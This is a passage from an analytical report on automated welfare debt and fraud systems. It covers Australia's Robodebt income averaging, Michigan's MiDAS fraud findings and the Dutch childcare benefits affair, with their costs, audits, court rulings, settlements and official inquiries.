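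Human Services could have asked for a new law or given up averaging, but it did neither. On 27 February, Withnell told DSS that a revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts. Averaging nevertheless stayed in the plan, and he then had staff remove the passage describing it from the Cabinet proposal. They replaced the passage with a statement that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed" or how the department calculated overpayments, and marked on the checklist that the proposal required no legislation.

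This assurance weakened DSS's opposition but did not end it at once. On 4 March a DSS lawyer advised that the package would need at least some amendments, and the next day the branch manager told Human Services to say so in the proposal. An official acknowledged his email, but the department did not add the warning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that two Human Services officials may have sincerely believed that the law already allowed averaging, or may have misread separate advice that the spending was constitutional. Later in March, DSS sent over its own list of possible legal changes, which no longer included any for this part of the package.

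The Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015. It was one of 51 proposals from the portfolio, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had asked for no more than three pages on it, plus the checklist. Ministers on the committee relied mainly on shorter summaries, which set out the financial effects and the views of the central departments. The Department of Finance opposed the measure, but nothing in the process, including that opposition, brought averaging to the committee's attention.

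A final internal check also failed. In May 2015, the Human Services director for the income test approved the design on condition that people could enter their earnings for each fortnight and that averaging was "the last resort". Under the old process, "last resort" meant after staff had approached the employer, but under the new one it meant after the recipient had failed to reply.

### The government asks for more savings

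In November 2015, the Expenditure Review Committee asked for further savings. Human Services offered to extend the matching to 2013–14 and 2014–15, which would add another 780,000 people. Its paper cited the "successful compliance outcomes" of the existing project, although the online system was not due until June 2016.

The department expected the extension to save $500 million to $1 billion in cash over four years, but more than $1 billion on the fiscal balance. The figures differ because cash savings appear when people repay, while the fiscal balance is an accrual measure and can improve as soon as the department raises a debt. A false debt therefore looks like a saving until someone successfully challenges it, and few people did.

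The minister returned that paper unsigned because events had made it out of date. But in its December budget update, the government announced the extension and put the savings at $1.3 billion over three years. Wilson recalled a colleague asking her around this time whether DSS should raise concerns with the minister. She answered that the "Government wants to do it", and DSS raised none. She said in evidence that she still believed Human Services had given up averaging.

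From then on, a minister who ended averaging would have had to explain a visible gap in the budget. The burden of continuing fell on recipients, who did not appear in the forecasts. Human Services also became more open about its plans. In a February 2016 paper, it explained that relying on tax data as "the primary evidence rather than just a trigger" would allow many more reviews.

### The warnings of 2017 and 2018

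By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning whether averaging was accurate or even legal. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to deal with operational problems, and the Ombudsman opened his investigation.

The Ombudsman's office asked DSS in February for any legal advice about averaging. DSS sent a document that combined its 2014 advice with new advice written after the investigation began. According to the Royal Commission's findings, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, the new advice was incorrect, and the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. DSS also gave the Ombudsman's office a misleading explanation of why the two differed, claiming that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging. DSS held back the instructions for the 2014 advice, and those instructions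 described essentially the scheme that Human Services later built.

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 accepted that the system was consistent with legislation and policy, and Human Services resumed it. The investigation improved the treatment of some recipients but also gave the government an independent opinion to cite against its critics.

Human Services had meanwhile hired the consultancy PwC to advise on the system's operational problems. PwC's report was largely complete in mid-2017, but the department paid the rest of the fee without receiving the report. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told PwC not to deliver it, in order to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later asked PwC for records of such an instruction. PwC produced eight documents, none of which contained a record of one.

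Some recipients won their cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where members decided that averages did not prove the debts. Each ruling settled only that case, so Human Services could accept the loss, drop the debt and continue to average everyone else's income. DSS's policy staff had anticipated this in 2014, when they wrote that the department could not let a debt of this kind reach a tribunal and would have to investigate fully if anyone asked for a review. Human Services staff had supposed that appeals would correct the method, but the appeals helped only the people who made them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for bringing significant first-tier decisions to the attention of senior officials, and recommended that those decisions be published.

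Renée Leon, who took over from Campbell as head of Human Services in late 2017, raised doubts about the scheme's legality with her chief counsel, Annette Musolino, in 2018. The Royal Commission found that Musolino had dishonestly overstated the arguments in its favour. That year, DSS received a draft opinion from outside lawyers that averaging was unlawful, but never had it finalised. A department that leaves legal advice in draft can avoid deciding what to do about it. The Royal Commission recommended that, within three months, departments either finalise such advice or record why they had not.

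The Solicitor-General's opinion of September 2019 largely confirmed what DSS's policy staff had written in November 2014. The government could have had the same answer nearly five years earlier, before it raised any debts under the scheme.

### Savings and costs

Bill Shorten, then Minister for Government Services, read out the main figures from the Royal Commission's estimates of the scheme's costs and savings (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The savings in the table below are the commission's total cost minus its net cost.

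| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of January 2015 | $1.2 billion | Gross savings and debts over four years |
| Forecast for the extension | $1.3 billion | Savings over three years from two more years of data |
| Estimated savings | about $406 million | The commission's estimate of what the scheme saved |
| Costs | $971.4 million | Setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme, and incidental costs |
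| Net cost | $565.2 million | Costs minus savings |

The two forecasts cover different periods and may use different accounting methods, so their sum would not mean much. But the scheme failed even as a way to cut spending. Actual savings were about a third of the first forecast alone, and the government spent $2.39 for each dollar it saved.

Press reports give various larger figures for the cost, mostly because they include refunds and cancelled debts. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of almost $2,000 each. It also reported a settlement of $1.2 billion in 2020, while SBS gives $1.8 billion for the settlement the Federal Court approved in 2021. The totals probably differ in how much cancelled debt they include. Such figures help to show how much the government wrongly claimed, but they exaggerate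 its loss. Refunding money it had no right to take is not an expense in the same sense as paying staff, and when it cancels a false debt, it gives up only money it was never owed.

### Harm to recipients and the two settlements

The harm to recipients went beyond the amount of the debt. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had $11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). SBS broadcast an account of a man who took his own life after receiving a notice. Individual testimony cannot establish how common the worst outcomes were, but the Royal Commission heard a great deal of it and described the effects as "varied, extensive, devastating and continuing".

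Many people suffered this distress without owing anything. The commission wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a passage Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report was released. None of this affected the savings figures, because paying a false debt out of fear added as much to them as paying a real one.

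The first class action settlement provided little for people's distress. It included $112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Services Australia paid the compensation to around 400,000 people in late 2022, an average of about $280 each. More than half received under $300, and a quarter received under $50.

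The court approved a second settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is over four times the Royal Commission's 2023 net figure, which predates the second settlement.

After the approval, it was still undecided how much the company that had financed the case should receive. The company took the matter to an appeals court in August (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). The payments could also have reduced people's benefits, because a lump sum could count as income. The government proposed to exempt the compensation, which was for about 125,000 people, from both tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Parliament passed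 the bill within about a week of its introduction (OPAX, 2026, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*).

### The corruption findings of 2026

In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people, in a sealed chapter, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, the NACC's inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An independent delegate, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals, and an investigation began in April 2025 without the commissioner's involvement. Investigators heard in private from all six people and 33 other witnesses.

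The investigation reported in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officials while the departments prepared the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison, Campbell, Musolino or Catherine Halbert, a DSS manager who had helped handle the Ombudsman's request.

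These conclusions conflict with some of the Royal Commission's. The Commission rejected Morrison's evidence that officials told him averaging was an established practice, and it questioned whether he knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the new report cleared him on both points. Averaging was a long-standing practice, but only as a last resort.

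The findings against Withnell and Wilson help explain why two important checks failed, since Cabinet and the Ombudsman both depended on what officials told them. But they only partly explain what went wrong. Before Withnell misled anyone at DSS, its officials had held back their own advice over Christmas, and Human Services had based its estimate on cases nobody had reviewed. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, blamed a wider attitude. She was struck by how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator.

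Nobody is likely to face criminal charges as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and key admissions by Withnell and Wilson are inadmissible in criminal proceedings. The Commission therefore did not refer either of them to prosecutors. De Somerville called that decision "grossly disappointing".

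## Michigan: automatic fraud findings in unemployment insurance

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to issue tens of thousands of fraud findings. MiDAS compared employers' reports with workers' benefit claims and, like the software behind Robodebt, could assign earnings to weeks in which a person had earned nothing. Robodebt usually ended in a debt with a 10% penalty, but in Michigan a worker who did not answer a questionnaire could be recorded as having deliberately deceived the state and face a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

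### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

In March 2011 Governor Rick Snyder signed a law that cut state unemployment benefits from 26 to 20 weeks and funded fraud-detection software, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The agency hired FAST Enterprises to build MiDAS and a consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, to advise it and manage the project. CSG helped write the tender. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the tender required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and decide cases on existing information when people did not reply.

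Many of the mismatches came from wage records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but a worker's entitlement depended on what she earned each week. The agency could spread the quarterly total evenly over 13 weeks, so someone who worked for the first five weeks and claimed benefits for the other eight appeared to have hidden eight weeks of work.

The agency seems to have used this method in Khadija Cole's case. It decided that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014, which matches a quarterly total of about $9,535 divided by 13. It demanded $362 for each week, or $4,706, plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case does not establish that her benefits had been paid correctly. But the identical weekly amounts are hard to explain as a record of what she earned.

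CSG had recommended spreading wages when the employer did not respond and the worker gave no credible figures. The agency adopted the idea, and its policy director later said he had not reviewed whether it was legal. The US Department of Labor, which oversees the state programmes, eventually disallowed using averaged wages to show that someone had worked in a particular week.

After a mismatch, the software sent the worker a questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply through the agency's website, or 14 by post. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes the state auditor general's description of the form. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information to get benefits, and another was why she had thought she was entitled to them. The agency found fraud if she answered yes to the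 first question. It could still find fraud if she answered no, because three of the seven listed answers to the second question had the same result. Answering that she needed the money could count against her, although needing money doesn't show whether she had lied.

If a worker did not reply in time, MiDAS also made a finding of fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, noted that MiDAS had no programming that could determine whether someone had intended to mislead the agency. The agency was therefore using a missing reply or a ticked box as a proxy for intent. Better wage records would have prevented some of the mismatches, but they could not have shown whether a worker who misreported her pay had lied or made a mistake.

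The wording of the form made mistakes more likely. CSG had advised the agency to state the amount at issue and explain that the employer's information pointed to an overpayment. The agency's new form did neither, and it dropped the old form's warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. But CSG also suggested removing some of the answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that the overpayment resulted from a mistake.

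Staff were involved in many cases, but they applied the same decision rules. The case log shows who took each step, and the word "batch" marks the steps the software took by itself. In the file of Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, the software issued decisions and closed the cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### Unread notices and automatic collection

People who chose electronic communication received the questionnaire and the decision in an online account, along with an email asking them to check it. Often they had stopped claiming benefits long before these arrived. Patti Jo Cahoo last received benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire in May 2014 and found her guilty of fraud a year later, demanding $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. She acknowledged deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving letters in her account unread because she was no longer seeking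 benefits.

Paper letters were no more reliable when people had moved. The agency wrote to Mendyk at an old address, and much of its mail came back undelivered. Between May 2014 and July 2016, it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She accepted that she should have updated her address and had reported the wrong wages, but said it was a mistake. She too later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency. These cases are poor evidence of how many people were innocent, but they show that the agency could take thousands of dollars from a person without anyone establishing that the person knew of the accusation.

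A worker who did open the decision would find two notices with the same title and form number. In one, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid her, and in the other it accused her of deception without giving its reasons. She had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that she could appeal later with good cause. After 30 days, the software sent a demand for the overpayment, penalty and interest. If she did not pay, it arranged for the state and federal tax authorities to divert her refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

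A fraud finding also mattered in bankruptcy, where a court can cancel many ordinary debts but generally not those that arose from fraud. Gerdes describes the agency routinely asking courts to preserve both the overpayment and the penalty. In a case decided in 2016, Judge James Boyd refused to treat the agency's finding as conclusive, partly because the agency had held no hearing. He heard the evidence himself and still ruled for the agency, because Barrid Green had claimed benefits for 102 weeks while hiding part-time work for the city of Grand Rapids.

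### What the state auditor found

Michigan's auditor general published two audits in 2016. The April audit, which Gerdes reproduces in part, counted 60,324 findings of intentional misrepresentation on 47,350 claims between October 2013 and March 2015. The auditors examined 60 of these findings. In 46 of them, the claimant had not answered the request for information. Those 46 findings concerned 22 people, whose penalties totaled $184,795, an average of about $8,400 each. The sample is small and counts some people more than once, but it suggests that fraud findings often followed a claimant's failure to respond.

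The auditors accepted that the agency had met the state and federal requirements for contacting claimants, but thought it should have tried harder to reach them before deciding they had committed fraud. They also found that the agency's decisions lacked the facts and reasons the law required, and the agency agreed that it should include them.

The February audit found that judges upheld 8% of the agency's misrepresentation findings on appeal, compared with 21% of its decisions in other cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% included findings that judges modified or sent back, as well as those they reversed. People with strong cases may also have been more likely to appeal, so these figures cannot be applied to everyone the agency accused. The appeals system struggled with the volume, and its backlog peaked at more than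 26,000 cases in April 2015.

### The 93% figure and the larger review

The most widely quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a first review that the agency carried out in 2016 after pressure from Congressman Sander Levin and the Department of Labor. By then the state had counted 53,633 cases that the system had flagged as fraud (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The agency reviewed 22,427 fully automatic cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017).

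The agency then reviewed cases with some staff involvement, and completed a larger review in August 2017. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results as percentages, and the approximate numbers of reversals below are calculated from these.

| Group of fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
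|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic, first review, 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, interim results, May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Fully automatic, full review, August 2017 | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, full review, August 2017 | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All findings in the full review | 62,784 | about 44,000 | 70% |

The better estimate of the share of automatic findings reversed is 85%, because it covers many more cases. If the cases in the first review were all part of the larger group and their results did not change, about 74% of the remaining automatic findings were reversed. This figure is uncertain because the agency's categories seem to have shifted. In May 2017 it reported about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, but in August it reported 22,589 cases referred to an investigator.

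The full review left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. Even if judges had rejected the fraud finding in every one of those cases, the overall rate would have risen only from 70% to about 72%.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so none of the percentages above is the share of people who owed nothing. By the agency's own later judgement, about 15% of the automatic fraud findings were correct, but the share of correct overpayment findings must have been higher.

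In the interim results for cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often did not do. Some of these claimants may have been overpaid, but the agency could not prove it. In another 5% of the reversals, it determined that there had been no overpayment. It owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases, averaging roughly $800. In many of the others, it owed nothing because it had never collected the penalty.

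The agency withdrew more than four in ten of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled, a smaller share than for fully automatic findings. The difference does not measure how much human judgement helped, because the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators, and staff used the same decision rules and averaged wages. An investigator who accepts a claimant's silence as proof of fraud will often reach the same result as the software.

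### Penalty income and the pressure to find fraud

The penalties gave the state a financial reason to find fraud rather than honest error. Repaid benefits return to the trust fund that pays unemployment insurance, while penalties and interest go into a separate account within the contingent fund (Gielczyk, *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, 2019). Most of that fund's money can be used to run the agency's parent body, the Talent Investment Agency, and for purposes such as job training (Michigan Compiled Laws, 2022). When someone repays a $1,000 overpayment caused by an honest mistake, the trust fund gets $1,000 back. A fraud finding can add $4,000 for the contingent fund, if the person pays.

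Income from penalties grew, and politicians used it in the state budget. The Michigan League for Public Policy, which campaigns for people on low incomes, described a "huge increase" and objected when the state House voted to use some of the money in place of general tax revenue. The legislature and governor had already taken $10 million to cover a budget gap. Once a budget depends on such income, ending the fraud findings leaves a shortfall, much as ending averaging would have in Australia.

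This does not show that officials designed MiDAS to raise penalties. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) lists raising revenue among the system's purposes, along with efficiency and reducing fraud. But according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), the goals in the February audit included better customer service and more accurate data. The legislature used the money after the system was running, so that is better evidence of why the state might have tolerated the findings than of why officials wrote the rules.

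The evidence for two other pressures is more direct. The tender was for a system that could make decisions without staff, so saving labour was part of the design from the start. CSG also advised the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture", in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. That reluctance had been an informal check, but the consultants treated it as a defect. However, CSG proposed that MiDAS only suggest a decision for an examiner to review, though an examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval.

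Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in 2014, conceded that there had been occasional hiccups but said the system "did what we thought it was to do." Her claim was largely true when judged against the tender. The software could take a case from an unanswered questionnaire to "issue closed" without staff, and no step in that process checked whether the accusation was correct.

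### The end of automatic findings, and who paid

Moffett-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions turned off in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, a Department of Labor official warned her that fraud findings required a complete investigation and could not come from an automated system. She replied that her agency had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. In November the department formally concluded that the practice had violated federal regulations.

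In early 2017, the state settled a federal lawsuit, Zynda v. Arwood. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state agreed to stop collecting on the fraud findings from this period until staff had reviewed each case individually and sent a new notice. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. In July 2017, the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases, to refund $21M*. After the full review, the agency began refunding $20.8 million.

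Cahoo and four other claimants sued the contractors and several officials for depriving them of property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. FAST and CSG argued that the agency had set the rules, but the district court let the claims against them continue, reasoning that both companies had helped create a system whose bad decisions were foreseeable. It dismissed the claims against three officials but not those against Moffett-Massey and Geskey. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reported that in June 2023 a divided appeals court sharply criticised Michigan's use of the system but held that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury.

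Bauserman v. State of Michigan, a class action filed in state court in 2015, challenged the agency itself. The plaintiffs sought the return of money the agency had taken and a ruling that its practices were unlawful. The case settled for $20 million. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, the plaintiffs were to receive more than the full amount the agency had falsely claimed from them. In August 2024, nine years after the automatic findings stopped, the school still wrote that the plaintiffs "will receive" the payments.

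## The Netherlands: full repayment of childcare benefits

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax office could be right about an error and still demand far too much money. A parent who could not prove she had paid the last €100 of her childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. A statistical model selected some of the parents for checks, but the size of their debts depended on how officials, and later judges, interpreted the law. In Australia and Michigan, by contrast, software created false debts by assigning income to weeks in which people had not earned it.

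### Payment first, checks later

Childcare benefit began in 2005 and covers part of the cost of formal childcare. Parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. Parents on the lowest incomes get the most benefit. According to the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about 583,000 households received the benefit at the time of its 2020 investigation.

The Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration paid childcare benefits in advance, based on parents' expected earnings and childcare use, and settled the correct amount later. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes a computer system so inadequate that until 2011 the department could check claims only after paying them, in some cases five years after. Even a careful parent could end up with a debt. An official told the inquiry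 that misjudging childcare by half an hour a day could mean a difference of €1,200 by the end of the year, and that 15% of parents faced high repayments although they had met all the conditions.

Those were genuine overpayments, but the debts that ruined people were usually larger and came from what officials called the "all or nothing" approach. A parent had to prove that she had paid the full cost of childcare. She also needed a contract stating the hourly rate, hours and duration, signed by her, the childminder and the agency. If part of her contribution or a signature was missing, the department set her benefit for the year at zero and asked for all of it back, although she had already spent it on childcare.

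In one case, a parent had paid €11,775.56 of the €11,891 that childcare cost for 2013. The shortfall was €115.44, just under 1%, and the department set the year's benefit at zero. The department knew the exact shortfall, so better records would not have helped this parent.

For a simpler example, suppose that childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and the parent should contribute €1,000 but can prove that she paid only €900 of it. The amount she has to repay depends on the rule:

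| Rule | Calculation | Repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Full repayment | The whole benefit | €9,000 |
| Cut the benefit by the missing share of the contribution | 10% of €9,000 | €900 |
| Collect only the missing contribution | €1,000 − €900 | €100 |
| Cut the benefit by the unpaid share of the costs | 1% of €9,000 | €90 |

Law professor Marseille told the inquiry he was convinced the courts would have accepted the second rule. Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior finance minister) responsible for benefits, favoured the third for a time in 2012. The government adopted the fourth in December 2019. Full repayment costs the parent 100 times as much.

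A parent with a debt could normally ask for a repayment plan suited to her income, and after two years she did not have to make further payments. She lost this option if officials thought the debt was probably due to "malice" or "gross negligence". She then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or €375 a month in the example. If she fell behind, the tax office could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

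Officials applied one of these labels to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later random check found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record a reason or explain it to the parent, so it is not the share of people who had made no mistake. In a February 2016 memo, an official proposed automatically applying the label to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The inquiry committee could not establish what happened to the proposal. Under the full-repayment rule, a €100 mistake could easily produce a debt above that threshold, so the size of a debt was weak evidence of intent.

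### Group investigations of childcare agencies

Many parents came under suspicion because of the agency that arranged their childcare. In August 2013 the tax administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to find "facilitators", people who organised fraud for others. CAF staff followed up tips, visited childminders and agencies, and sent recommendations to the Benefits department. Until mid-2016, the department often responded by stopping benefits for all of an agency's clients from a set date. Each family then had to prove its entitlement with many documents. The department sent no reminders, and one missing document could be enough for a repayment demand covering several years.

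The best-known investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency called Dadim. It began with two tips from a municipal health service in 2011. CAF staff made 16 visits to childminders in late 2013, and on 10 April 2014 the department decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. The team did not visit the agency itself until late May. The tax administration then discussed the case with its criminal investigators and prosecutors, and they concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim, but the department continued to treat the parents as suspects.

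Senior officials knew innocent parents would be caught. In February 2014 Hans Blokpoel, the managing director in charge of the CAF, described an agency's clients as 80% "bad" and 20% "good". He later said these figures were assumptions and that he had meant them as a warning. Peter Veld, the head of the tax administration, accepted the approach. The officials had in effect assumed a precision of 80% without measuring it. Even if that figure was right, about 60 of the 302 families at Dadim would have lost their benefits despite doing nothing wrong. That same month, managers lowered the standard for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

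The checks that followed were unlikely to correct the assumption, because most files would have incomplete paperwork whether or not the parents had cheated. The Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, already knew that about 80% of childminding agencies lacked timesheets. It nevertheless approved a project to drive poor-quality agencies out of business, partly by cutting off their clients' benefits. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, said he had not realised that this meant targeting parents.

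Veld told the inquiry that parents were supposed to be able to get wrong decisions corrected. In practice, the department explained its decisions poorly and handled objections slowly, without enough independence from the staff who had made the original decision. Its technical coordinator recommended compensation for the CAF 11 parents in March 2017, and the National Ombudsman did the same that August, but most of these parents waited until late 2019 for compensation.

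### The risk classification model

The department also used a risk classification model to select applications for checking. It was a self-learning model, which developers trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it used several dozen indicators. Its target variable was therefore whether an application was incorrect, which is much broader than whether the applicant had committed fraud. (The model Amsterdam later tested on welfare applicants also learned from past cases.)

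One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was improper and discriminatory and had lasted at least from March 2016 to October 2018. A model trained on past checks can give foreign citizens higher scores even when they make no more errors than anyone else, because more of their errors will be on record if officials have examined their applications more often or more strictly.

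The group investigations may have added to this problem. In February 2014, managers decided to add the CAF's files to the sources for risk selection. If developers also trained the model on those files, it would have learned partly from officials' suspicions about entire groups.

The tax office also kept and used records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which are irrelevant to a childcare benefit claim and which it should have deleted by January 2014. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the tax office's misuse of nationality data, Computable reported.

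When the model selected an application, staff checked it by hand and could ask for more documents. Use of the model can therefore account for why some groups faced more checks and some people waited longer for their money, but not for the size of the debts. An official who found the €100 shortfall in the example would have demanded €9,000 whether the file had come from the model, a tip or a random draw. Officials, not the model, also stopped the benefits of whole groups and decided which parents had been malicious.

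The biased model made foreign citizens more likely to face a check, and the full-repayment rule meant that a small mistake could cost them a year's benefit. Under the same rule, a fair model would have spread the ruinous debts more evenly. Under a proportionate rule, the parent in the example would have owed €90, but the biased model would still have been unlawful.

### How anti-fraud work came to pay for itself

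Politicians had been promising to be tougher on benefit fraud since at least 2010, when a new coalition also announced large cuts to the tax administration. The pressure increased in the spring of 2013, after the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. Weekers went to the department to tell staff that "enough is enough". The cabinet set up an anti-fraud committee under the prime minister, Mark Rutte, which confirmed that each new anti-fraud measure should have a business case.

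The gang had not claimed childcare benefit, but the new checks would bring in the most money there. Under a business case from 2013, the Benefits department received €25 million a year for extra checks, including €16.5 million from the childcare budget. In return, it had to recoup the €25 million every year by reducing incorrect awards. It hired the equivalent of about 100 full-time staff from April 2014, so it had to recoup about €250,000 a year for each new post.

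Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the department at the time, said the returns came from ordinary work, such as turning down applicants who did not live in the Netherlands. The department was counting benefit it would otherwise have paid, so a wrong decision could count as a saving, as in Australia.

The full-repayment rule made such a target much easier to reach. To recoup €25 million, the department would have needed about 2,800 cases like the one in the example at €9,000 per family, but about 278,000 at €90 per family, or nearly half of all recipient households. The actual difference was smaller, because some of the recovered money came from people who were entitled to nothing under any rule.

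Weekers told the inquiry that the business case would have been a perverse incentive only if the department had treated it as a target. The experience of Blankestijn's successor, Agaath Cleyndert, suggests that it did. On her second day in the job, in December 2018, she had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks. The staff who should have handled them had spent the previous months on checks, so that the department could achieve the savings in the business case.

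But the financial motive does not explain the origin of the full-repayment rule, which the department adopted in 2009, about four years before the business case. In September 2014 its managers even decided to allow proportionate amounts in some cases, and the tax administration asked the Ministry of Social Affairs to change the law. Officials at the ministry refused in January 2015, and neither minister followed up. The business case is better evidence of why the department looked for so many errors and was slow to deal with objections than of why it demanded full repayment.

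### The courts

The law did not explicitly require full repayment. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, what to do about parents who had not paid their contribution. He advised setting a lower benefit after looking at each case, but added that the strict reading was "arguable". The department chose the strict reading and sought court confirmation of it.

The Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak, the judicial division of the Council of State and the highest court for these cases, has acknowledged that it accepted the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 until October 2019. Under one section of the law, a parent owed the whole amount of any recovery, and the judges took this to mean that the department could not reduce a demand, however harsh the result. In June 2016 they ruled explicitly that the department could not consider the costs a parent had paid or the parent's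 personal circumstances.

Officials then treated the rulings as a limit on what they could do. In December 2012, Weekers agreed to ask clients of De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency under investigation for fraud, for no more than their unpaid contributions. On 19 December the Council of State upheld full repayment in a case involving the agency. By February his officials were advising him to demand full repayment. He consented because he did not feel able to depart from the law as the highest court had interpreted it, although the department had chosen full repayment itself and asked the court to approve it.

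Legal experts disagree about how much freedom the department still had to be lenient. Marseille thought the judges would have accepted a more lenient policy if the department had adopted one. Another professor, Zijlstra, who reviewed the rulings for the inquiry, thought this possible but unlikely.

In the case that ended the rule, the department defended it as a deterrent. It argued that if parents risked only a correction for overstating their costs, they might do so in the hope that nobody would check. This is a reasonable concern about deliberate overclaiming and the best argument for the rule. But a missing signature does not indicate deliberate overclaiming, and the government could already impose fines of up to 100% of the sum for fraud.

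The judges began to change their position in April 2019, when they held that a shortfall of €115.44 was too small to justify taking away the benefit for 2013. On 23 October they abandoned the all-or-nothing approach. The relevant legislation had not changed, but they now read it as allowing the department to base the benefit on the costs a parent had actually paid, and they required the department to weigh the consequences for the parent. The judges explained in the judgment, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) reproduce with a commentary, that they had seen from the large number of cases over the years how serious and widespread the financial effects were.

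Bart Jan van Ettekoven, a member of the division, later wrote that it had stayed too long in a "strict groove" and could have helped to correct the system earlier. The government had already decided on proportionate repayment two weeks before the ruling, so the change did not come from the court alone.

### The inquiries and the compensation

The 2020 committee of the House of Representatives concluded that the tax administration, the legislature and the courts had breached basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised affected families at least €30,000 each, according to DutchNews.nl (2021).

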